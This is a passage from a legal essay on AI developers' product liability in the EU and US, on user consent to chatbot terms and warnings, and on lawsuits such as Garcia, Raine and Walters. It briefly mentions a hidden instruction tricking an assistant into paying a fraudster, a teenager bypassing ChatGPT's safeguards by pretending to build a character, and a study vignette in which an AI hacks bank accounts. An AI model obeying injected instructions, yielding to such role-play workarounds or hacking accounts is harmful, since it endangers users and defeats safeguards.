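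The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 31, an introductory paragraph explaining the articles, that a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". So even a specific disclosure that one answer in 5,000 contains a wrong dose wouldn't protect a manufacturer from liability if its assistant's doses were less reliable than the public is entitled to expect.

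However, under Article 7, courts must also consider how the manufacturer presents the product, including its labels and instructions. People may reasonably expect less of a prototype offered only to researchers than of an assistant advertised to families. It is hard to tell a label that truthfully describes a product's purpose from one that merely excuses its faults, but comparing the label with the rest of the marketing can help. For example, the label "experimental" is unlikely to help a developer much if its advertisements show a grandmother asking about her pills.

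Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behavior, so a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. By this reasoning, the unpredictability that excuses the elevator maker in Matthias's example would instead be a reason to hold it liable, because it chose to build an elevator that could behave in ways it did not expect.

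On a modest reading, the recital means that developers can't excuse a defect by saying that the behavior was unexpected. It doesn't make them liable for every harmful surprise, because recitals only help courts interpret the articles, and under the articles Ana has a claim only if the product was defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, as the maker of an elevator that learns might. Article 11(2) closes this important loophole for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release raises less difficulty, because any fault in them was there from the start.

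### Proving a defect

A claimant who can't explain how a model works might seem to have no chance of proving what was wrong with it. Article 10 still requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it tells courts to presume a defect in several situations:

- The developer fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
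- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The lawmakers' example is a glass bottle that explodes.

Courts must also presume the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her damage, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of such difficulty and provides that a claimant can show the difficulty without explaining an AI system's particular characteristics.

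Ana would start with her record of the conversation and the leaflet. If the assistant recommended ten times the dose on the leaflet, she could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, like the bottle. If the dose was 20 percent too high, she would more likely ask for the developer's test results and rely on the complexity rule. The developer can contest each presumption, for example by showing that her illness had another cause. It can't defend itself just by saying that nobody understands the model, because that now supports her case. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the complexity rule even easier to use, which may conflict with the directive.

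### Defects that nobody could discover

The developer's best defense may be Article 11(1)(e), known as the development risk defense. It exempts developers from liability if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. At first sight, it seems to suit learned behavior, which developers themselves describe as impossible to predict fully.

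The defense depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, even if no one could predict each occasion on which it would cause harm. If an assistant gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 5,000 and the errors are independent, the chance that 15,000 test questions reveal at least one error is $1-(1-1/5000)^{15000}$, or about 95 percent. A developer can run and mark that many questions with software, so it could hardly call the defect undiscoverable.

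A developer also can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the fault. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the company itself knew. If researchers elsewhere had published a test that exposes the fault, a developer that never read their paper would lose the defense. The recital also refers to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Suppose no known method could find an assistant's fault in January, researchers describe one in June, and Ana falls ill in September. On the more natural reading, the defense fails, because the developer could still have updated the model.

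That leaves new kinds of fault, such as an unknown way two assistants might mislead each other. Even for these, the result depends on the country. Covington (2025), another law firm, lists nine states that have chosen to keep the defense, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Finland's draft continues its practice of not allowing it, so a developer could avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland for the same fault in the same assistant.

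### What Ana's agreement could still do

Article 15 prohibits contract terms and national laws that limit or exclude the developer's liability to the injured person under the directive, including national caps on the amount. A waiver would therefore have no effect even if Ana had read it, understood it and wanted it. The European rule also makes no exception for powerful and well-informed consumers, a possibility the American Law Institute left open.

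Under Article 13(2), a court can still reduce Ana's damages, or refuse them altogether, if her own fault helped to cause the harm. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. Ignoring the leaflet in the packet could be another example.

This could give disclosure an indirect effect on liability. Words that are void as a contract term might still be evidence that Ana knew about the danger. If the developer had used the box to tell her to check every dose because one in 5,000 was wrong, and she took a surprising dose without checking, a court might fairly assign her part of the loss. The generic sentence is much weaker evidence that she was at fault, because it names nothing she should have done differently. Ticking the box is hardly a fault in itself, since the developer offered the assistant for people to use. If a court refused all damages merely because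 she knew the assistant could err, it would in effect restore the waiver that Article 15 forbids.

Other people's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the developer's liability. If a hacker exploits a weakness that makes the assistant defective and Ana is hurt, the developer owes her full compensation, though the developer may be able to recover some of that from the hacker.

### Injury and lost savings

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Ana's illness is a kind of harm the directive covers. The developer would mainly object that the assistant only gave her information, and that information is not a product according to recital 13.

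The Court of Justice of the European Union made that distinction under the old directive in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice in a printed newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Ana was likewise harmed only because she read advice and acted on it.

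The comparison isn't exact, because the newspaper printed one mistaken text, while Ana's assistant generated its answer by running software. The same recital expressly makes software a product because it can cause damage when it runs. If every answer counted as mere information, the law would largely exclude chatbots, even though lawmakers deliberately extended it to AI systems. An American appeals court made a similar distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). It rejected a product claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, but suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Ana probably has the better argument, though European courts haven't yet decided the question under the new directive. The objection would hardly arise if the assistant had controlled a pill dispenser and released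 the wrong dose itself.

The savings Ana paid to the fraudster, however, are a purely economic loss, since the payment didn't injure her or damage any property. Under recital 24, such a loss doesn't by itself trigger liability. She can claim the wages she loses while ill because they result from an injury. If the hidden instruction that tricked the assistant had deleted her family photographs instead, she could claim the cost of restoring them. A limit somewhere is understandable, since one software fault can cause financial losses to millions of people and firms at once, though it seems odd to protect her photographs and not her savings. American product law has a similar limit and mostly leaves purely financial losses to contract.

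ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes how this affects software that acts for its users. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries that a defect causes, but not for lost money. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. Ana could still sue the developer over her savings for breach of contract or, in some countries, for negligence. Article 15 would not protect her in those claims, and the developer's terms could matter a great deal.

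## What users understand when they click "I agree"

Ana has probably never read the developer's terms, which were behind a link when she signed up. A court may still hold her to them, because contract law mainly requires that she had a fair chance to read them. Informed consent, however, depends on what she understood.

### How many people read the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. So few readers probably can't protect everyone else, although defenders of standard terms often argue that a careful minority does, because sellers compete for its business.

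Making the terms easier to see doesn't seem to help much. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used similar records for 47,399 households that visited 81 software sellers. Displaying the license more prominently had almost no effect on how many people read it, and those who read it were equally likely to buy whether its terms were balanced or one-sided.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency. As Sovern recounts in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, they also made users "immediately assign their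 first-born child" to the network. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses. Older people did little better. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later version with 500 people aged 50 and over, most of whom accepted terms that could require them to give up a kidney.

The kidney clause was never going to be enforced, and people may sensibly assume that a court would strike out such a clause. But someone who trusts the terms without reading them doesn't know what they contain. The developer can tell how common it is to skip the terms by counting how many users open the link.

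These studies are weaker evidence about the sentence beside Ana's box, which she could read in a few seconds. The main doubt about that sentence is whether she would have learned anything useful from it.

### Feeling bound by unread terms

People who ignore the terms when they sign up often take them seriously later. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) reports experiments in which most people regarded consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated ones, but would hold consumers to both. Flaws in how a company obtained agreement made people doubt that there was a contract, but had almost no effect on whom they blamed when the customer lost out.

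Wilkinson-Ryan argues that an extra disclosure can hurt customers, contrary to the common view, because it may make them look more at fault even if it changes nobody's decision.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) reports four studies using scenarios in which a seller made a false claim about a product or service and the buyer signed an unread contract that contradicted the claim. The law gives such buyers considerable protection, but lay respondents thought that the buyer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. Legally trained respondents did not. The fine print also made people less willing to sue, complain or tell others what had happened. Telling them about the consumer protection laws changed some of their views but didn't fully undo the effect.

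Meirav Furth-Matzkin found in an experiment on leases that tenants whose leases contained an unenforceable clause were more likely to bear costs that the law places on the landlord (*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, 2019).

A void waiver can still save a developer money. Suppose 100 users in Vienna each have a valid claim worth €3,000, and the developer's terms include a waiver that the European directive makes void. If 40 of them read the waiver after they are harmed and decide not to claim, the developer saves €120,000. General language could have the same effect, such as the statement in Anthropic's terms that use is "solely at your own risk" (quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, 2026).

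Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied buyers who had lost money to a dishonest seller. People who are seriously ill may be more persistent than those buyers, and they are more likely to see a lawyer, who would know that the waiver is void. The waiver probably deters people most when they have lost a few hundred dollars, because hardly anyone pays for legal advice over that amount.

### How courts decide that a user agreed

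Clickwrap means online terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box. American courts usually find that a contract exists if the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user clearly signaled agreement. Most disputes concern a looser arrangement, in which text near a button states that pressing it means accepting the terms.

*Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how closely judges examine the screen. Katherine Chabolla signed up for a trial of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, and later sued over charges to her account. ClassPass sought arbitration under its terms, but a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused. On one screen, the notice said that she agreed by "signing up", but the button was labeled "Continue". Another screen had a line about agreeing to the terms near a "Redeem now" button, but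 didn't explain that pressing the button meant agreeing. In the same year, the Fourth Circuit held in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* that subscribers to a streaming service had received reasonable notice of its terms and accepted them by signing up.

Ana's developer has an advantage over ClassPass because she ticked a box as a separate act. But the sentence beside the box describes how the assistant behaves and doesn't mention the terms, which may be a mistake. Unless the page also told her that ticking the box or signing up meant accepting the terms, she could argue that she agreed only to that sentence. The developer could easily fix this by adding "I agree to the Terms of Use" with a visible link. That would greatly strengthen its position in court, but Ana would learn nothing more about doses or fraud.

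Neither result depended on whether the customers understood the terms. The judges looked at the size and color of the text, its distance from the button, and the wording of both. A doctor who obtained consent to surgery this way would have done very little of what the law requires, even if the patient's signature was clear.

A developer can reply that contracts have never required reading. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2013) discusses the traditional "duty to read" rule, which treats people as agreeing to any terms they had an opportunity to read before signing. Except in cases of fraud, a court presumes that the signer read and understood the terms, even if she can prove that she didn't.

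There are good reasons to hold people to terms they accepted without reading. Otherwise, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read the terms, and careful readers would be worse off than careless ones. The rule also saves time, since few people would rent a car if the clerk first had to test them on the insurance clauses.

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, gave a more realistic account in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that people who sign a standard form actually agree to the few points they discussed and the general type of transaction, and give blanket assent to the other terms as long as those are not unreasonable or indecent. This explains why a clause about a first-born child would fail even though 93 percent of students clicked to accept it.

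The duty to read supports a waiver better than it supports assumption of risk. A waiver is a contract term, so it may bind Ana even if she didn't read it, within the limits that courts and legislators set. But implied assumption of risk usually depends on what she actually knew, and presuming that she read the terms doesn't show that she knew the risk.

### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a short warning while people use them. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

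This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier studies typically gave an adviser, so they may have had little trust for a warning to reduce. The trial was also too small to rule out that the warning halved the odds of switching or doubled them.

A reminder to verify the AI's advice did help on one of two kinds of task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Four hundred Americans answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They then received advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with the reminder. On the logic questions, this group was better than the control group at telling when to follow the advice, but on the jars it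 was not. Unlike Ana, who had no dose in mind when she asked for one, all the participants had worked out their own answer first, so they had something to compare the advice with.

The warning most like Ana's concerned training data. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might therefore be of poor quality. The warning didn't significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. About 55 percent of participants gave a wrong answer when asked what the study had told them about the data, but excluding these participants didn't change the result. The chatbot's answers were correct, so readers weren't wrong to believe them, but they had no way of knowing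 that.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This gives some support to specific disclosure, although Blanchard and colleagues stress that the evidence is limited. They also note that a company's advertising may undo its warnings, since people have less reason to check a tool that the company promotes as reliable.

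Even a specific figure can mislead if it describes the model alone. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues summarize, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, if Ana's developer measured one wrong dose in 5,000 using complete, well-written questions, the rate could be much higher for hurried users who forget to mention their other medicines.

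Users may also not understand that an AI's behavior is learned. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compared how students explained a language model's errors before and after they trained a small model themselves. The 162 pairs of answers contained 20 mentions of training data beforehand and 62 afterwards. A student may know about training data without mentioning it, but the first figure suggests that most of them didn't naturally connect a chatbot's mistakes with how it had learned. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that informal and technical accounts can coexist even among researchers, so someone who can explain training correctly may still assume at another time that the assistant looked a dose up in a table.

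### Whom people blame

In a YouGov survey of over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, only 3 percent said the customer is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives false information. Fifty-four percent chose the company using the chatbot, and 26 percent chose the chatbot's developer.

How people assign blame depends on the story and on who else they could blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people in Britain and the United States about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. In a later experiment, the story included a developer who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants then rated the user as a smaller cause of the harm, while their ratings of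 the AI hardly changed. It may therefore help Ana if a jury hears in detail what the developer did before release.

By contrast, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that working with an AI can increase a person's share of responsibility. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, described a two-member bank team that made a mistake, without showing which member had caused it. Participants assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. They saw the AI as less free to act on its own. The humans described were employees doing their jobs, so the result may not carry over to a consumer at home.

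A court can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as a weight-loss plan that caused harm or an AI system that deleted business data. About 36 percent put some of the fault on the AI. They then learned that it couldn't legally bear fault, and divided the fault again.

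Three of these mock jurors began with the same division of fault, giving 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company that ran the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows how they reallocated the AI's share, and what the victim would recover from a $100,000 loss under ordinary comparative fault.

| Juror's approach | Victim | Company | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
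| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved fault toward the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

In 73 percent of the decisions that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Scaling explains much of that shift, but in 27 percent the victim or user received more than scaling would explain. In the wrong-dose case, Ana is both the victim and the user, so fault that moves to either role could reduce her damages.

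None of these experiments varied whether the user had seen a disclosure, so they don't show how ticking the box would affect Ana's share. Wilkinson-Ryan's findings on fine print suggest that ticking it could increase her share. If so, a generic notice might make her look more to blame without making her more careful. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors to consider what information the notice actually gave her.

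### Better ways of asking

A developer that wanted real consent could warn people at the moment of risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million real browser warnings. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malware or fraudulent sites, and Chrome users clicked through about a quarter. But Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate. The design and type of warning matter, and people may stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. For Ana, this favors a full-screen warning before the assistant pays a large sum to a new account, rather than a line of gray text under every answer.

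A comprehension quiz would test understanding directly. In a 2004 *JAMA* article, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed attempts to improve informed consent to medical research. Understanding scores rose significantly in all five trials that tested participants and explained their mistakes, though the reviewers warned that some people might have memorized the answers. Longer conversations with staff also seemed to help, while videos and other multimedia usually made no significant difference. An AI developer could ask, "What should you do before taking a dose the assistant suggests?" and withhold medical answers until the user gets it right. But quizzes drive away customers, so a developer has an incentive to make its quiz very easy.

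The developer could also ask for separate consent to each dangerous function, leaving payments and medical advice off until the user turns them on. Research on phones suggests that this would reveal objections that a single "I agree" box hides. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's Android phones, then asked the owners about specific occasions. The owners would have liked to block over a third of the requests, although they had accepted the permissions when they installed the apps. The sample was small, but the result is easy to understand, since someone may be happy for a map app to use her location while she is driving but not at midnight.

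All these methods take up users' attention, so developers would have to choose what to ask about. Ayres and Schwartz propose surveying users about what they expect and saving prominent notices for terms that are worse. Under their proposal, courts would presume such terms unenforceable if the company had left them in the fine print. When they surveyed users about Facebook's terms, users guessed many provisions correctly but were too optimistic about a few. Ana probably expects the assistant to recommend a bad film now and then. She may not expect to bear the whole loss if it pays a fraudster, so a warning about that would be worth the interruption.

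In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that rules requiring disclosure, from mortgage forms to medical consent, generally fail, and they doubt that better design can fix them. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read, understand and use them. If 60 percent of users read a notice, 60 percent of those understand it and 60 percent of those act on it, it affects only about 22 percent of users. Simplifying one form does little about the hundreds of others, and many people don't want to make so many decisions. Legislators keep requiring disclosure partly because it looks cheap and few people object to it.

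The browser warnings are a partial exception. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that a full-screen warning works as much by obstructing users as by informing them. Their argument is convincing for long forms and generic sentences, but less so for a single question asked just before a dangerous step.

If people rarely absorb disclosures, a developer that relies on Ana's consent is in a weak position, because the disclosure is poor evidence that she knew the risk. A default limit of $100 on payments to new accounts would protect most of her savings even if she never read the disclosure.

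## AI companies' terms of use in court

Ana's imaginary developer could copy its terms almost word for word from companies that sell real chatbots. Several have relied on their terms after users or their families sued. The clearest victory for a company so far, in a Georgia defamation case, didn't depend on the plaintiff having agreed to anything.

### What the current terms contain

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1 and cover ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users agree that they rely on the output at their "sole risk". They must check it for accuracy and may not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also forbids them to use output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including medical ones. Read literally, this rule might cover Ana's question about her own dose.

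Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also leave the risk with the user. They include a warning that an answer may look accurate because it is detailed but still be wrong, which would be more useful to Ana. For example, a dose of 12.5 milligrams twice a day looks as if it came from a leaflet.

The American version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on July 30 and covers Search, Maps and many other services. Google tells users not to rely on any of them for medical, legal or financial advice unless that service's extra terms allow it.

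Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Users agree to bear all the risks of using what the chatbots generate, according to ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer and User Risk Assumption*, an archived record of the company's terms. They also release the company from "any and all losses" and must bring any claim within a year, according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated review that quotes the terms.

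The companies differ more on money and procedure. Each cap in the table is the larger of the two amounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most a user can claim | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 or 6 months' fees | $200 or 12 months' fees | $100 or the fees paid |
| Must consumers indemnify the company? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |

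If Ana paid $20 a month and lost $30,000 in savings, she could claim at most $240 under OpenAI's or Google's terms and $120 under Anthropic's. All three caps apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's doesn't cover gross negligence or willful misconduct. Courts are much more willing to void such limits for physical injuries than for lost money, so a cap is more likely to hold for Ana's savings than for her illness. In 2025 the Supreme Court of California held that a contract can't cap damages for willful injury.

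Anthropic asks consumers to indemnify it against claims that arise from their use of the service, including actions Claude takes for them. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses for an indemnity. Under terms like Anthropic's, a developer that had to pay Ben could try to recover the money from Ana, even if she had not been careless.

In arbitration, a private decision-maker, often a retired judge, hears the case without a jury. The decision binds both sides but sets no precedent for other users. OpenAI and Character.AI also bar class actions, though both let users take small claims to court.

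### Whether the terms mention learning

None of the four companies plainly tells users in these terms that the system learned its behavior in training and that nobody wrote it. OpenAI comes closest, attributing errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Character.AI has users acknowledge that AI-generated chats are unpredictable "by their nature". Together, these two phrases nearly match the sentence beside Ana's box. Anthropic describes large language models as frontier technologies that are still improving, and Google's general terms give no reason for errors.

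OpenAI's explanation is a little misleading. A model that had learned the wrong dose would still give it to Ana even if it always chose the most probable word, instead of choosing partly at random as most chatbots do. Attributing errors to a system's "nature" also makes them sound outside anyone's control, although the developer chose the training data, the rewards and the tests.

All four companies make generic disclosures, though Anthropic's warning about convincing detail is somewhat more specific because Anthropic describes a recognizable kind of mistake and tells users to confirm the answer independently.

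### Losses caused by agents

Under Anthropic's terms, users are responsible for all of Claude's "Actions", meaning what it does when it runs software or deals with other systems for them. Users also accept that Actions may contain errors or not "operate as you intended". If Claude misread an instruction and paid the wrong account, Anthropic could point to this clause, even though the user neither chose nor wanted the payment. Anthropic also forbids users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities.

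Banks are also trying to avoid bearing these losses, as JPMorgan Chase did with its warning about giving agents login details. An American bank can't do this by contract alone, because federal law voids terms that waive customers' protections for electronic payments. It has to rely on an exception in Regulation E, which limits what customers lose to unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem promptly. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

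The rule fits a customer who gives her card and PIN to a nephew. How it applies to software is less clear, but a bank could argue that Ana gave her login to the developer, which counts as a person under the rule because it is an organization. If a court accepted that argument and enforced the developer's cap, Ana would recover $240 of her $30,000.

### Three uses of a term

A company that has been sued can use its terms in three different ways:

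- **As a waiver.** The user gave up the claim, part of the money or the right to go to court.
- **As evidence of misuse.** The user broke a rule, so the harm is wholly or partly her own doing.
- **As evidence of belief.** Because of the warnings, a reasonable person would not have taken the output as fact.

Only a waiver needs a valid contract. A company can use a warning as evidence of what a reasonable reader would believe, even against someone who never saw the terms. Only this use of the terms has clearly helped a chatbot developer win a final judgment. Waivers have put pressure on families to leave court, and the misuse argument has so far appeared mainly in pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case.

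### Waivers and Character.AI

Some parents sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over harm to their children, and Google asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. According to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), the parents replied that Character Technologies had "buried" the arbitration clause in its terms and could not enforce it against children. But they said they had no practical choice except to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable. American courts usually allow this when a contract clearly gives the arbitrator that power.

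Doe (2025), a mother who testified anonymously before a United States Senate committee, said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company had made it clear that the family would otherwise be stuck in appeals for years. This is one side's account, and whether a 15-year-old can agree to such terms is a separate question. If the account is accurate, the clause worked much like the void lease terms that tenants obey, because the threat of delay was enough to make the family comply.

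Megan Garcia filed the best-known case against Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots, modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes the company's main arguments for dismissal, which were that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. The main arguments did not include a waiver.

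In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She accepted that ideas and expressions are generally not products, and cited a decision rejecting a product claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat*. But she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design. A Florida court had earlier taken the same view of Lyft's app after a Lyft driver hit someone. Conway also let a claim proceed that Google was liable as a component maker.

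If a chatbot is a product, the American rule against sellers' disclaimers weakens the company's waiver. Judge Conway's decision on warnings may matter as much. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge held that this was enough for a failure-to-warn claim. The claim therefore concerns a warning to the parent, who would not have seen anything Character.AI showed her son when he signed up.

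When ruling on a motion to dismiss, judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia's case never went to trial, because the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, whose terms they did not publish. Terms.Law reports that four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas also settled. The *Garcia* ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that the app was defective or that a $100 cap would have been unenforceable.

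Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share whatever it has left, so even a family that defeats the waiver may recover little.

### Misuse and the Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

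In its November answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family had quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context.

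OpenAI's answer to the complaint also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI blaming "improper use of ChatGPT" and stating that its policies prohibit using the chatbot for "suicide" or "self-harm". OpenAI noted that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that nobody may bypass the safeguards. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the family's complaint acknowledged Adam easily got past the warnings, for example by pretending he was "building a character".

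OpenAI also cited the "sole risk" clause, the natural basis for pleading assumption of risk. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists OpenAI's defenses as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Assumption of risk isn't on that list, which may be incomplete. The defense would be a poor fit anyway, since OpenAI would have to prove that a 16-year-old in distress knew and appreciated what the chatbot might do to him.

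Breaking a rule can make a user responsible for an injury only if the breach helped cause it. If Ana shared her password with her sister, she would breach OpenAI's terms, but the breach would not have caused a wrong dose she received the next day.

California law makes the misuse argument even harder to win. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A company that bans self-harm conversations and trains its model to give out a crisis hotline number during them foresaw that they would happen. The ban OpenAI cites is therefore good evidence against its claim that the use was unforeseeable.

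Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages through comparative fault, which seems right in some cases. An adult who repeatedly disguised his questions to get past refusals would have a weaker complaint than someone who asked once and got an answer. A court might reasonably expect much less of a teenager in a crisis.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). Nobody programmed the specific answers Adam received, but the objection still applies because whether ChatGPT answers a question depends on training and safeguards that OpenAI controls. Even if OpenAI forbids a question in its terms, it still has to decide whether ChatGPT should answer it.

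OpenAI reports that a California court has since brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers said they planned to file more. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the terms of use help OpenAI in the *Raine* case.

### Warnings and what readers believe

The Georgia case began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT responded that it couldn't open his link, but then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the story was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

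In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the user, would not have taken ChatGPT's accusation against Walters as a statement of fact, because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, ChatGPT had said that it couldn't read the document, and Riehl himself hadn't believed the accusation. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence, and it counted OpenAI's warnings among the precautions the company had taken. Finally, it found that Walters had suffered no actual damage.

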